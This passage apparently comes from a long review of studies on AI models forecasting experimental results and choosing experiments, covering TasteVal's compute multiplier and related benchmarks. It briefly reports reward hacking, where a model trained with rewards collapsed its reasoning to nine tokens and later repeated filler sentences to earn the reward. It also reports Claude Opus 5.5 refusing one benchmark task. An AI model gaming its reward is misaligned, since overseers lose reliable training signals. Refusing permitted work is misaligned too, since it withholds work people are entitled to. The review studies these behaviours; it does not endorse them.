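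Testing on new ideas is the best safeguard against remembered answers, but the sample is even smaller. Random guessing would get 21 or more of the 33 pairs right about 8% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from roughly 47% to 78%, so the result is compatible with both pure guessing and the 77% on published ideas. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the 33 new ideas beat the existing method. If most of them had won, or most had lost, a forecaster could score well by always giving the same verdict.

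### Does the newer idea usually win?

Researchers seldom write up their failures, so a predictor trained on papers could pick whichever idea looks like the authors' own without predicting whether it would work.

Wen and colleagues tested whether their system relied on a related shortcut, favouring the newer idea in each pair. Its accuracy differed little between pairs where the newer idea won and pairs where the older one did, whereas a predictor using that shortcut would have done badly when the older idea won. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which did not mislead the system much.

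Then they had a language model propose hundreds of other features that might distinguish the ideas their system preferred. For each of the 289 features that passed a check, they measured the system's accuracy separately on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and pairs where it pointed to the loser. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. So the system relies on features such as how specialised an idea is, but it is usually right even when they point to the loser.

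These checks don't show how well a crude rule would do by itself, but another study makes it possible to calculate this. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on results from Papers with Code. This website, now closed, kept leaderboards that ranked published methods on particular benchmarks. They extracted 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 leaderboards and used 869 of the pairs for testing. Unlike Wen and colleagues, they asked which idea would do better on one specific benchmark, and they compared methods from different papers.

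Under the same two-order scoring rule, Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 25.3% before fine-tuning on the winners and 77.1% after. GPT-5, a much larger model that received no special training, scored 61.1%.

In this test set, the newer idea was better in 482 pairs and the older one in 185, while 202 pairs came from the same year. A rule that always picks the newer idea and guesses at random on same-year pairs would score 67%. That is higher than GPT-5's score, although GPT-5 didn't receive the dates and lost credit for conflicting answers. Mule and colleagues sorted their pairs by the size of the gap between the two ideas, which shows where the rule works best.

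| Gap between the two ideas | Always pick the newer idea | Fine-tuned Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 standard deviation | 63.6% | 70.9% |
| About 2 standard deviations | 68.0% | 85.6% |
| About 3 standard deviations | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| All test pairs | 67.1% | 77.1% |

When the gap between two methods is very large, their dates alone predict the result almost as well as the trained model does. Large gaps often separate methods from different periods of AI research, and a method's description can reveal its period by mentioning a technique that didn't exist earlier.

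The fine-tuned model does more than pick the newer idea, because it was right on 69.7% of the pairs where the older idea won. It scored 84.9% when the newer idea won and 65.4% when both came from the same year. The 65.4% figure is probably the most relevant to a research team, which usually has to choose between ideas that are all new.

### What carries over to new benchmarks

Mule and colleagues' main test is also easier than real forecasting because the training and test sets cover the same leaderboards and years, although no idea appears in both. A model can learn from the training pairs which kinds of methods do well on a particular benchmark, then use that to judge the test ideas. Its original training text may also have included some of the results, since Qwen3's developers haven't published a knowledge cut-off.

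The researchers therefore tested their models on two other collections. One has 705 pairs from leaderboards in fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with all results from 2024 or later. The other has 1,750 pairs that Wen and colleagues supplied.

| Model | Main test | Newer benchmarks in other fields | Pairs from Wen and colleagues |
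|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3, trained on winners only | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 61.1% | 46.0% | not reported |

The ability transfers fairly well to the pairs from Wen and colleagues, given that their fine-tuned system, which is far larger and can search for papers, scored 77% on its test set. It transfers much less well to other fields. A score of 49.1% could mean that a model has some knowledge but gives many conflicting answers, or that it has almost no knowledge but answers consistently. The collection also includes pairs with close results, which the main test leaves out. On the 52 pairs in which every paper dated from 2025 or later, the best trained model got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25, but this is too few pairs to show which is better.

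Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model gained 3 points for picking the correct winner and lost 3 for picking the wrong one. It could also gain or lose up to 1 point depending on whether it followed a format that separated its reasoning from its answer, but the reasoning itself was not graded.

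When the researchers applied this method directly, the model reached 72.7% accuracy but eventually stopped reasoning, and its output shrank to nine tokens, just enough to satisfy the format and name a winner. After they penalised short answers, accuracy recovered to about the earlier level, but the model repeated a few sentences before giving its choice because that was the easiest way to earn the reward.

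To prevent this, they first fine-tuned the model on 170 explanations taken from papers. Fine-tuning alone produced a score of only 37.5%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to about 71%. Some of the resulting models wrote coherent arguments, while others wrote weak ones, such as claiming that an idea was better because it was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates.

Together with the failed attempt by Wen and colleagues, these results suggest that models learn to predict mainly from outcomes. Training on actual results helped a great deal, with or without an explanation, while training to imitate plausible-looking arguments helped little. Reasoning trained with rewards did slightly better on unfamiliar benchmarks and worse on familiar ones, perhaps because it relies less on facts about particular leaderboards. The differences are only a few percentage points, so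 the evidence for this explanation is weak.

### Why published papers are a skewed teacher

A research team needs to know how often proposed ideas succeed, but a predictor trained on papers learns the success rate of published ideas, which can be very different. When the two ideas in a training pair used by Mule and colleagues came from different years, the newer one did better about 76% of the time. Inside a laboratory, the success rate for new ideas might be 5%.

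If an idea has a feature that is three times as common among successes as among failures, a forecaster can update the idea's probability of success by converting it to odds, multiplying by three and converting back.

- Starting from 76%, as in the published pairs, the probability rises to about 90%.
- Starting from 5%, as in the laboratory, it rises to about 14%.

A predictor that learned only from papers would therefore be far too confident in the laboratory, even though it had learned the feature correctly. If the base rate were the only difference, the team could easily fix this by dividing the predictor's odds by the published odds of success and multiplying by the team's own odds. This would improve calibration without changing the ranking of ideas.

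Selective publication can also reverse the ranking. Suppose researchers try two kinds of idea 100 times each and publish every success. The first kind works 5 times and the second 40 times. If they publish none of the first kind's failures and a tenth of the second kind's, the literature contains five positive results for the first kind, and 40 positive and six negative results for the second. The first kind then appears to work 100% of the time and the second 87%, although the second is eight times as likely to work. More training on those papers would not reveal the error.

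The descriptions of experiments in papers are also misleading. Before publishing, researchers have usually fixed whatever went wrong and dropped the parts that didn't help, so the paper describes the version that worked. Mule and colleagues observe that the explanations in papers often consist of insights that researchers gained only after seeing the results. A team deciding what to run next has a rough plan, which may still contain the kinds of flaws that researchers fix before publishing.

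The labels are also not fully objective. If researchers put more effort into tuning their own method than the rival ones, the comparison partly measures that difference in effort. Wen and colleagues employed checkers who removed the unfair comparisons they noticed, but a reader often can't tell how carefully researchers tuned a rival method.

Accuracy fell from 77% on published ideas to 63.6% on unpublished ones, as one would expect if these problems mattered. But there were only 33 unpublished pairs, so the drop could be due to chance. It could also be due to the subject, since all 33 were about prompting.

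### Learning from complete records of experiments

Laboratories' own records, which include failed runs, are a better source of training data. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* tests how much such records help. Without changing Claude Opus 5's parameters, the study put past experiments and their results in the model's prompt and asked it to predict how much a new change would improve on a reference system.

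The measure of success is Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted ranking of experiments with the actual one. It is 1 if the rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. The table also includes nearest neighbours, a much simpler method that predicts an experiment's result from the results of the most similar past experiments.

| Type of experiment | Past records | Opus 5 without records | Nearest neighbours | Opus 5 with records |
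|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (OLMo3) | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a model mathematics from a stronger one | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Making a finished model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The average rises from 0.51 to 0.77 without any fine-tuning. If predictions and results follow a bell curve, this means pairwise accuracy rises from about 68% to 79%.

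Part of the benefit comes from looking up similar cases. For OLMo3, nearest neighbours alone achieves more than half of the improvement. But the language model with records outperforms nearest neighbours in every case, and by the most where only 34 records were available. A model that already knows a lot about AI training seems to need fewer examples.

Experience from one project can also help in another. The researchers gave 244 records from four training projects to Opus 5 and asked it to rank experiments in a fifth. Its average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.63 without any records and 0.36 for nearest neighbours. Copying past results is risky, however. Variants of Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, had mostly helped in the other projects, so nearest neighbours predicted that one would help in a project called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon,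 and the change made its model worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly even without records, presumably because it took the starting point into account.

Records also mattered more than the choice of model or the amount of reasoning, at least on OLMo3. Without records, 13 language models had correlations between −0.36 and 0.62. With records, the range was 0.64 to 0.90, so the worst model with records did better than the best one without them. Raising one model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89.

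Untrained models can do poorly partly because they lack local facts, such as the reference system's weaknesses and the effects of changes the team has already tried. A human researcher new to the project would have the same problem. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) prompts the model to separate direct comparisons with past experiments, which rely on such facts, from reasoning about mechanisms, and to forecast the median result of a single run.

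These conditions favour prediction because most experiments within a project are variations on the same system. Each figure in the table also comes from a single split of the records into past and future cases. It is less clear how much old records would help with ideas that change the system completely, for which a good forecast would often save the most computing power.

### Forecasting the size of an improvement

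Bansal and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on models without special training or past records. They gave each model the idea, the current code and its score, and the exact changes to the code. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas and Kimi K3 for 69%, with the other three models in between.

This is far better than the untrained models of 2025 did, but the task was different. The newer models could inspect the code, which specifies an idea much more precisely than a paper summary does. Removing the code changes from the prompt made the three strongest models less accurate, though most of these differences were within the margin of error. The researchers also asked for half of the ideas to lower the score, so that the results would be evenly spread. A change meant to lower the score is probably easier to spot than a sincere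 attempt that fails, even though the researchers asked for plausible proposals and many moved the score in the opposite direction to the one intended. A team whose ideas are all meant to help should therefore expect less than 82% accuracy.

Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an *R*² of 0.94 on a task about detecting toxic comments, but only 0.39 on one about identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model with good average accuracy will be reliable on the laboratory's own problem, and would have to compare the model's forecasts with results on that problem before relying on them.

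More reasoning helped the three strongest models somewhat. For Opus 5.5, *R*² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. Information about the data helped only Opus 5.5, even though the effect of an idea often depends on the data. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relied more heavily on such information in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, giving language models a checked report on the dataset and asking which of two solutions would do better. The models were right in 61.5% of 18,438 comparisons. An agent that used these forecasts to decide what to run still reached its results about six times as fast as one that ran everything.

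Forecasts can be useful even when they are much less valuable than a real test. *MLE-World* (2026) took 153 points from recorded projects on 17 tasks and generated four candidate programs at each. Running all four programs and choosing the one with the best validation score gave an average grade of 19.8. Choosing by predicted score gave an average 2.65 points lower.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared how well several generations of models predict experimental results. They used 1,173 experiments, some proposed by AI models and others by human experts, from 120 research projects on four TasteVal tasks. Each model read the task, a description of the new experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same project with their scores, then predicted the new experiment's score.

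Scores on different tasks have different scales, so the researchers divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the project. Suppose the earlier scores were 60, 66 and 62. The changes were 6 and 4, an average of 5. If the model predicts 63 and the next experiment scores 65, the model's error is 2/5, or 0.4. The researchers capped each error at 2, then averaged the errors within each task and across the four tasks. The cap keeps a few disastrous experiments from dominating the average, but it also limits the penalty for failing to predict them.

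Two simple rules serve as baselines. Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting that it will equal the best score so far gives 0.561. No method can achieve an average error below about 0.211, because scores vary randomly between repeated runs.

The newest models have an error of about 0.41, which closes about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. They have closed about 43% of the gap when it is measured from the better of the two simple rules. The error has fallen by roughly 0.05 per year since GPT-4 Turbo, which is slow compared with the progress in TasteVal's main experiment, where models choose the experiments themselves.

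Jaffe and Sherburn project that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a 95% confidence interval from October 2029 to December 2031. Their curve assumes that the error will eventually fall to 0.211, so the data determine only how fast it gets there. That limit is probably too low, because they measured variation from training and scoring but left out variation between a coding agent's valid implementations of the same description. If the true limit were 0.30, for example, models would already have closed about 64% of the gap, and the projected error of about 0.25 would be unattainable.

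The test also has no human comparison. The experts who took part in TasteVal proposed some of these experiments, but nobody measured how well they could predict the scores, so an error of 0.41 might be worse than an experienced researcher's or much better. For AI experiments, direct comparisons of models and people still come largely from the 45 pairs that Wen and colleagues gave their experts.

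## Choosing and interpreting experiments during a project

In a real project, a researcher chooses an experiment, sees the result, decides how far to trust it and chooses again, often dozens of times before the computing budget runs out. Forecasts help the researcher choose between experiments, but the researcher also has to think of the candidates and learn from the results. Misreading a result can send the rest of the project in the wrong direction, which is worse than the single experiment a bad forecast may waste. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal mainly to measure this wider skill, experimental taste.

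### How TasteVal works

TasteVal splits each project between two AI agents. The model being evaluated is the Researcher. It reads the data, searches the web, keeps notes and describes experiments in words, but it can't write or run experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment on a single H100 chip and reports the results without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next. Every Researcher works with the same Coder, so differences between Researchers should come from how they choose and interpret experiments.

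Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can learn the solutions in training, but they published one task that is not in the benchmark. The Researcher has to select 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The Coder trains a small model on the selection, and the score is that model's average error in predicting clean text in the nine languages. Each language counts equally toward the score, but the pool contains about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher therefore has to find out how much filtering helps and how many times the model can train on the same Zulu pages before repetition stops helping.

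In a sample exchange for this task, the Researcher's first experiment gives each language an equal share and filters nothing. This selection is unlikely to win, but it provides a baseline for later experiments.

A project ends after 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of real time, whichever comes first. Only time when the GPU is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher can think without using them up. After each experiment that produces a solution, the Researcher sees the solution's score on a validation set. The final result comes from a separate test set that the Researcher never sees. Normally, the solution tested is the one the Researcher has marked as official.

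For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and gave them the same Coder and budgets. They paid the experts to read about the field for 4–16 hours beforehand, and didn't allow them to use AI to design or interpret experiments. The expert baseline is the best human attempt on each task, and there were three attempts per task on average. A model's result is instead the average of six runs per task, so this part of the design favours the humans.

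### Working out the compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste by how much experiment compute a Researcher needs to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needs to reach the same score

The score is the lower of the two final scores, because that is the highest one both reached. Whichever did worse counts as having needed all 40 hours.

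Suppose a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. If a model passes 1 after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2, however much it improves afterwards. If another model finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert had reached 0.6 after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the multipliers across tasks with a geometric mean, so a model with a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another has an overall multiplier of 1, level with the experts.

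This comparison does not work for models far from human level. For example, every model that finishes below the expert's first solution gets the same multiplier, however bad the model is. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as additional reference points. They compare a recent model such as Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.0, then convert the result into multiples of the expert baseline. The conversion adds some uncertainty, because the ratio between two reference points can vary up to ninefold from task to task.

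Each project has one chip and runs one experiment at a time, so the multiplier applies to serial compute. A multiplier of 2 means the model reaches a given score in half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean the model could reach that score in the same time with half as many chips.

If each experiment takes two hours, a 40-hour project has 20 rounds, and each round can build on all the earlier results. Doubling the time allows 40 rounds. Adding a second chip instead allows 20 rounds of two experiments, and within a round, the result of one experiment can't inform the design of the other. AI companies run many experiments in parallel, so they can't assume that a multiplier of 2 is equivalent to having twice as many chips. Jaffe and Sherburn think a multiplier for parallel compute would probably grow faster than the serial one, but they haven't measured it.

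### Results

Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The final score in this table is the average result after the full budget, on a scale where the expert baseline is 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
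| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the expert baseline. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for all models and the experts barely changes its multiplier (2.25).

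The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. They also don't account for variation among experts, since Jaffe and Sherburn treat the experts' results as fixed. With so few experts per task, a different group might have set a noticeably higher or lower baseline.

An average project with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including chip time and all the AI agents. An expert's project cost $9,123, mostly in salary. A company could run about 32 projects with Opus 5.5 for the price of one with an expert, but each would still need 40 GPU-hours, so the cheap labour helps less at a company that is short of chips.

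The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before. The date of this change was estimated from the data and coincides with the release of GPT-5.2. With the two newest models excluded, the change still appears in 82% of resampled datasets. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8), with no statistically significant acceleration.

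### Why efficiency can race ahead of final scores

The two trends are compatible because progress slows during a project. Suppose an expert's best score is 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, so each doubling of time adds 0.1. A model that works twice as fast reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. A model that works four times as fast has a compute multiplier of 4, but it reaches 1.2 after 40 hours, only 20% higher than the expert's score.

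The published averages fit this pattern. The final score rose by roughly 40% for each doubling of the compute multiplier between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and by about 17% per doubling between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5.

So part of the acceleration may come from the shape of the curve. If final scores rise at a steady rate, models eventually reach the range where even an expert needs many hours for a small gain, and each further gain then saves more hours than the last. If so, the two doubling times should be closer together when projects end earlier, before progress has slowed so much. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated both trends for shorter budgets, the doubling times did move closer together. The multiplier's doubling time rose, and that of final scores fell to 10.5 months at a budget of five hours, though most of these shifts are within the margin of error.

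ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, found something similar in *EdgeBench* (2026). It gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields. Individual tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average score over time closely followed a simple curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^*β*)

Here *S*max is the limit the agent's score approaches, *t*mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and *β* is the steepness of the curve. If *S*max is 60, *β* is 1 and *t*mid is two hours, the score after 12 hours is 51.4. An agent that gets halfway in one hour scores 55.4, so doubling the speed raises the 12-hour score by only 8%. *EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months, close to TasteVal's figure, although most of its tasks are unrelated to AI research.

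A team with too few chips benefits from the hours saved, whatever the reason for the trend. But TasteVal's final scores show that results don't improve as quickly as the multiplier, which doubles every three months.

### Who the human experts were

The experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. They were capable, but not necessarily the best researchers in their fields. They were also new to their problems. The median expert worked for 67 hours, whereas a leading researcher may have spent years on one kind of system.

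The setup was also unfamiliar to the experts. One of the AI monitors rejects any description that would leave research decisions to the Coder. It rejected 5.6 descriptions per human project and 0.5 per Opus 5.5 project, mostly because the experts had left out details. Rejections did not count against the experts' 40 hours. Rejections per proposed experiment were 69% lower in the last ten GPU-hours than in the first ten, so the experts were learning how to brief the Coder.

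Not seeing the code may also have hurt the experts more than the models. One researcher Owen interviewed described writing the code as part of understanding an idea. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when Jaffe and Sherburn let it do everything itself and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, so the division of labour made no clear difference to the model. They didn't make this comparison for humans.

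TasteVal projects are also small. Each uses one chip, and scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes. A company training its largest models can't try two dozen full-size variants, so its researchers have to judge which findings from small runs will hold up in a run thousands of times larger. TasteVal doesn't measure that skill. Opus 5.5's 2.3 is therefore a comparison with the best of about three good researchers on a small problem. It doesn't show how the model would compare with the top people in the field, working at full scale and with their own AI tools.

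### Noise, novelty and unclear goals

An AI system can achieve a high compute multiplier despite poor research habits. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the human experts with the strongest runs first measured how much scores varied between identical experiments, then ignored any gain from a single experiment that was smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed.

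When a researcher tries many changes, noise will make some of them look like improvements. If 20 changes have no effect and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of one point, the best of the 20 will appear to improve the score by almost 1.9 points on average. A researcher who believes that result will base the next experiments on a change that does nothing.

TasteVal probably penalizes this mistake less than real research does. If a trained model turns out well by luck and becomes the official solution, it usually does well on the test set too. At a company, however, a small run is useful only if its gain reappears in the full-size run, and a gain that came from luck doesn't.

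Fable 5.1 also combined several training runs in one experiment, while the experts typically changed one thing at a time. It rarely stopped an experiment early unless the code had a bug, and it cancelled 0.6 experiments per project, compared with 5.4 for the experts.

To find out whether the models had come up with anything new, Jaffe and Sherburn took 540 official solutions, 30 from each of 18 models. Another AI model, Claude Fable 5.0, searched the literature and placed each solution in one of four classes:

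- Tuned solutions follow an existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings.
- Composed solutions combine published methods in a way that nobody has published.
- Modified solutions change the structure of at least one published method.
- Invented solutions contain a structural component that doesn't exist in the literature.

Fable 5.0 classed none of the 540 official solutions as invented. It also found no inventions among about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most efficient 10% of projects. If one in 180 official solutions were an invention, a random sample of 540 would contain none only about 5% of the time, so inventions are rare or absent under these conditions.

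But the humans invented nothing either. Of their official solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Combining known methods may be the best strategy when the goal is to improve a score in 40 hours on one chip. Most solutions from model projects with a multiplier of at least 0.5 were also composed, while tuned ones were most common below that. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models are less inventive than people. It does show that a model can beat these experts without inventing anything, so a high TasteVal score is no evidence that a model could find a fundamentally new method.

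Models also benefit from a clear target. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation set and the scoring rule, and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed.

| Model | Multiplier with the scoring rule | Multiplier without it | Share that remained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

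The multiplier roughly halved for both models, but with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had access to the scoring rule, so the lower figures don't measure how the models would compare with people who also lacked it.

Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that it guessed were similar to the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real scores poorly. Deciding what to measure is a large part of research on open questions, and Opus 5.0 seems to have done it better here.

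### Comparing single decisions

A complete project involves hundreds of decisions, so it is hard to tell which ones a model gets right. Two other studies use records of past work to examine one decision at a time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) draws on sessions from January to March 2026 in which the company's researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic selected 129 moments when the researcher had chosen a direction that set the work back before it recovered. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the first model's suggestion or the researcher's was better.

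Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points.

Neither figure shows that the models choose as well as the researchers. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time.

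As a rough estimate, if the 64% and 20% win rates from these two sets both held for Mythos Preview, detours would have to make up over two thirds of a researcher's decisions for it to win more than half of all comparisons. Anthropic's researchers probably don't go wrong that often.

The judge adds uncertainty. It had the results of the researcher's choice, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have failed for reasons no one could foresee. The judge also came from the same family as the models it was judging and may have been biased toward their answers. These problems affect the comparison between models less, so the rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone. Anthropic presents the result as an early signal, not a like-for-like comparison with people.

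Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, avoided this problem by using decisions where the outcomes of both options were known. They searched records of AI agents' work for forks, where the agent could have gone in either of two directions. Some forks come from two attempts at the same task, one of which succeeded. Others come from a single attempt in which the agent took one direction, failed and recovered with another. The model under test reads the work up to the fork and picks a direction. Of the 502 forks, 112 come from AI research tasks and the rest from software engineering.

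In one of the research forks, someone has damaged the part of a language model that turns words into numbers, and the agent has to repair it. The agent can retrain that part on ordinary text or, because the part's values look too small, try rescaling them by different amounts. Retraining reduced the error from about 10.5 to 7.4, while the best rescaling reduced it only to 10.1.

Each pair of options is shown in both orders, and a model gets credit only if it picks the right option both times, as in the test by Wen and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score, 59.7%, with research and engineering weighted equally. On the research forks alone, Opus 5 led with 64.3%.

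Pan and colleagues compare these scores with the 25% that random guessing would achieve, but this overstates how much better the models are than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answer when the order changed on only 54 of the 502 forks, and random guessing with the same consistency would score close to 45%. When each order is counted separately, the model was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

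Another model, GPT-5.5, sorted the forks by when the evidence for the right choice appears in the record.

| When the evidence appears | Forks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly visible before the fork | 158 | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| Implied by what came before | 219 | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| In the next observation | 56 | 44.6% | 31.5% |
| After further work | 69 | 21.7% | 21.0% |

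GPT-5.6 Sol probably did worse than chance on the 69 forks in the bottom row, and it seems to have picked the losing direction fairly consistently. It got 15 of them right in both orders. Counting each order separately, it would need conflicting answers on another 39 to reach 50% accuracy, but it gave only 54 conflicting answers in the entire test.

How the researchers selected the forks helps explain this. Many forks exist because an agent chose wrongly, and other models may find the same choice attractive. Pan and colleagues also removed any question that four AI judges could all answer from the wording of the options, which left a higher proportion of questions where the better option doesn't look better. Like Anthropic's 129 moments, these are decisions that somebody is likely to get wrong, so a model's accuracy over all the decisions in a project should be higher.

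Even so, the decline down the table is a concern for research, where the evidence came only after further work in 29% of forks, compared with 9% in engineering. Researchers most need to predict results when the evidence comes later, because nothing in the earlier record settles the decision.

Pan and colleagues also found that this kind of judgement can improve with training, though they tried it only on software engineering. They showed Qwen3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the right choice at each fork and had it write reasoning that led to that choice. They then trained a copy of the model to produce the same reasoning without being shown the right choice. The copy's score on tasks left out of training rose from 30.0% to 47.9%.

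They then gave the trained model's choices as advice to an agent working on 41 new software tasks, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. Perfect advice would have raised it to 39.0%. But the forks came from earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks, so the agent also learned from the advice which decisions would matter and what the main options were, which a researcher with a new problem has to work out alone.

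### Does better prediction explain better choices?

The compute multiplier has recently doubled every three months, while forecasts in TasteVal's prediction test have improved only slowly. If forecasting were the main skill behind choosing experiments, the two should have improved together. The difference has several possible explanations, and more than one may be right.

The gap could be partly a matter of scale, since a steady rise in accuracy can save a rapidly growing number of experiments. Suppose a Researcher thinks of 100 ideas, ranks them by forecast and runs only the top one. If forecasts and results follow a bell curve, this is as good on average as running several random ideas and keeping the best:

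| Correlation between forecasts and results | Random experiments needed to do as well |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 16 |
| 0.9 | about 50 |

Each time the correlation rises by the same amount, the saving roughly triples. Better forecasting could therefore explain much of the growth in the multiplier, even if forecasting, like final scores, has improved only gradually.

Or the models may have become better at generating ideas. Doubling the share of ideas that work halves the experiments needed per success, even if the Researcher is no better at telling good ideas from bad. This is hard to separate from prediction, because a model that drops a weak idea before writing it down has made an unrecorded forecast.

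Newer models also manage a project better. GPT-5 improved its solution after the first 30 GPU-hours in 21% of its projects, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 mostly kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution. GPT-5.2 marked an official solution in 65% of its projects, while Opus 5.5 always did. Persistence and good bookkeeping can raise the multiplier even if research intuition doesn't improve.

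Finally, the prediction test may not measure the forecasting that matters. It measures how close a model comes to the exact score of one experiment, but a Researcher mostly needs to know which of its options is best. A forecaster that predicts every score five points too high would do badly on the test but still pick the best option every time. The test also includes only experiments that some Researcher had already thought worth running, so it can't measure how well a model recognises the many ideas that nobody would try.

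Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment on thinking time gives some support for the idea that prediction matters. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. In another version, the model was not allowed to sit idle between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It was then 1.38 times as efficient as at the ordinary maximum setting on the same tasks and cost 53% more, but the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement.

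With the extra time, Opus 5.0 commonly wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run before seeing the results. It also searched the literature much more widely, so the benefit may have come from better ideas rather than better forecasts. The results from Pan and colleagues are somewhat more consistent with better ideas. When the models had both options in advance, more reasoning lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised that of a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 2.2, but neither change was statistically significant. On the research forks alone, however, Luna's accuracy rose from 43.8% to 54.5%, so extra reasoning may still help with some research decisions.

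More direct evidence comes from an agent that Zheng and colleagues built, which worked much faster when it used forecasts to decide what to run, even though more than a third of those forecasts were wrong. Prediction is therefore very likely one cause of good choices, but TasteVal doesn't show that it is the main one, because newer models have improved at everything else too. A cleaner test would give the same Researcher forecasts of varying accuracy and change nothing else, much as Pan and colleagues gave one agent both perfect and imperfect advice.

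## Judging which research problems are worth pursuing

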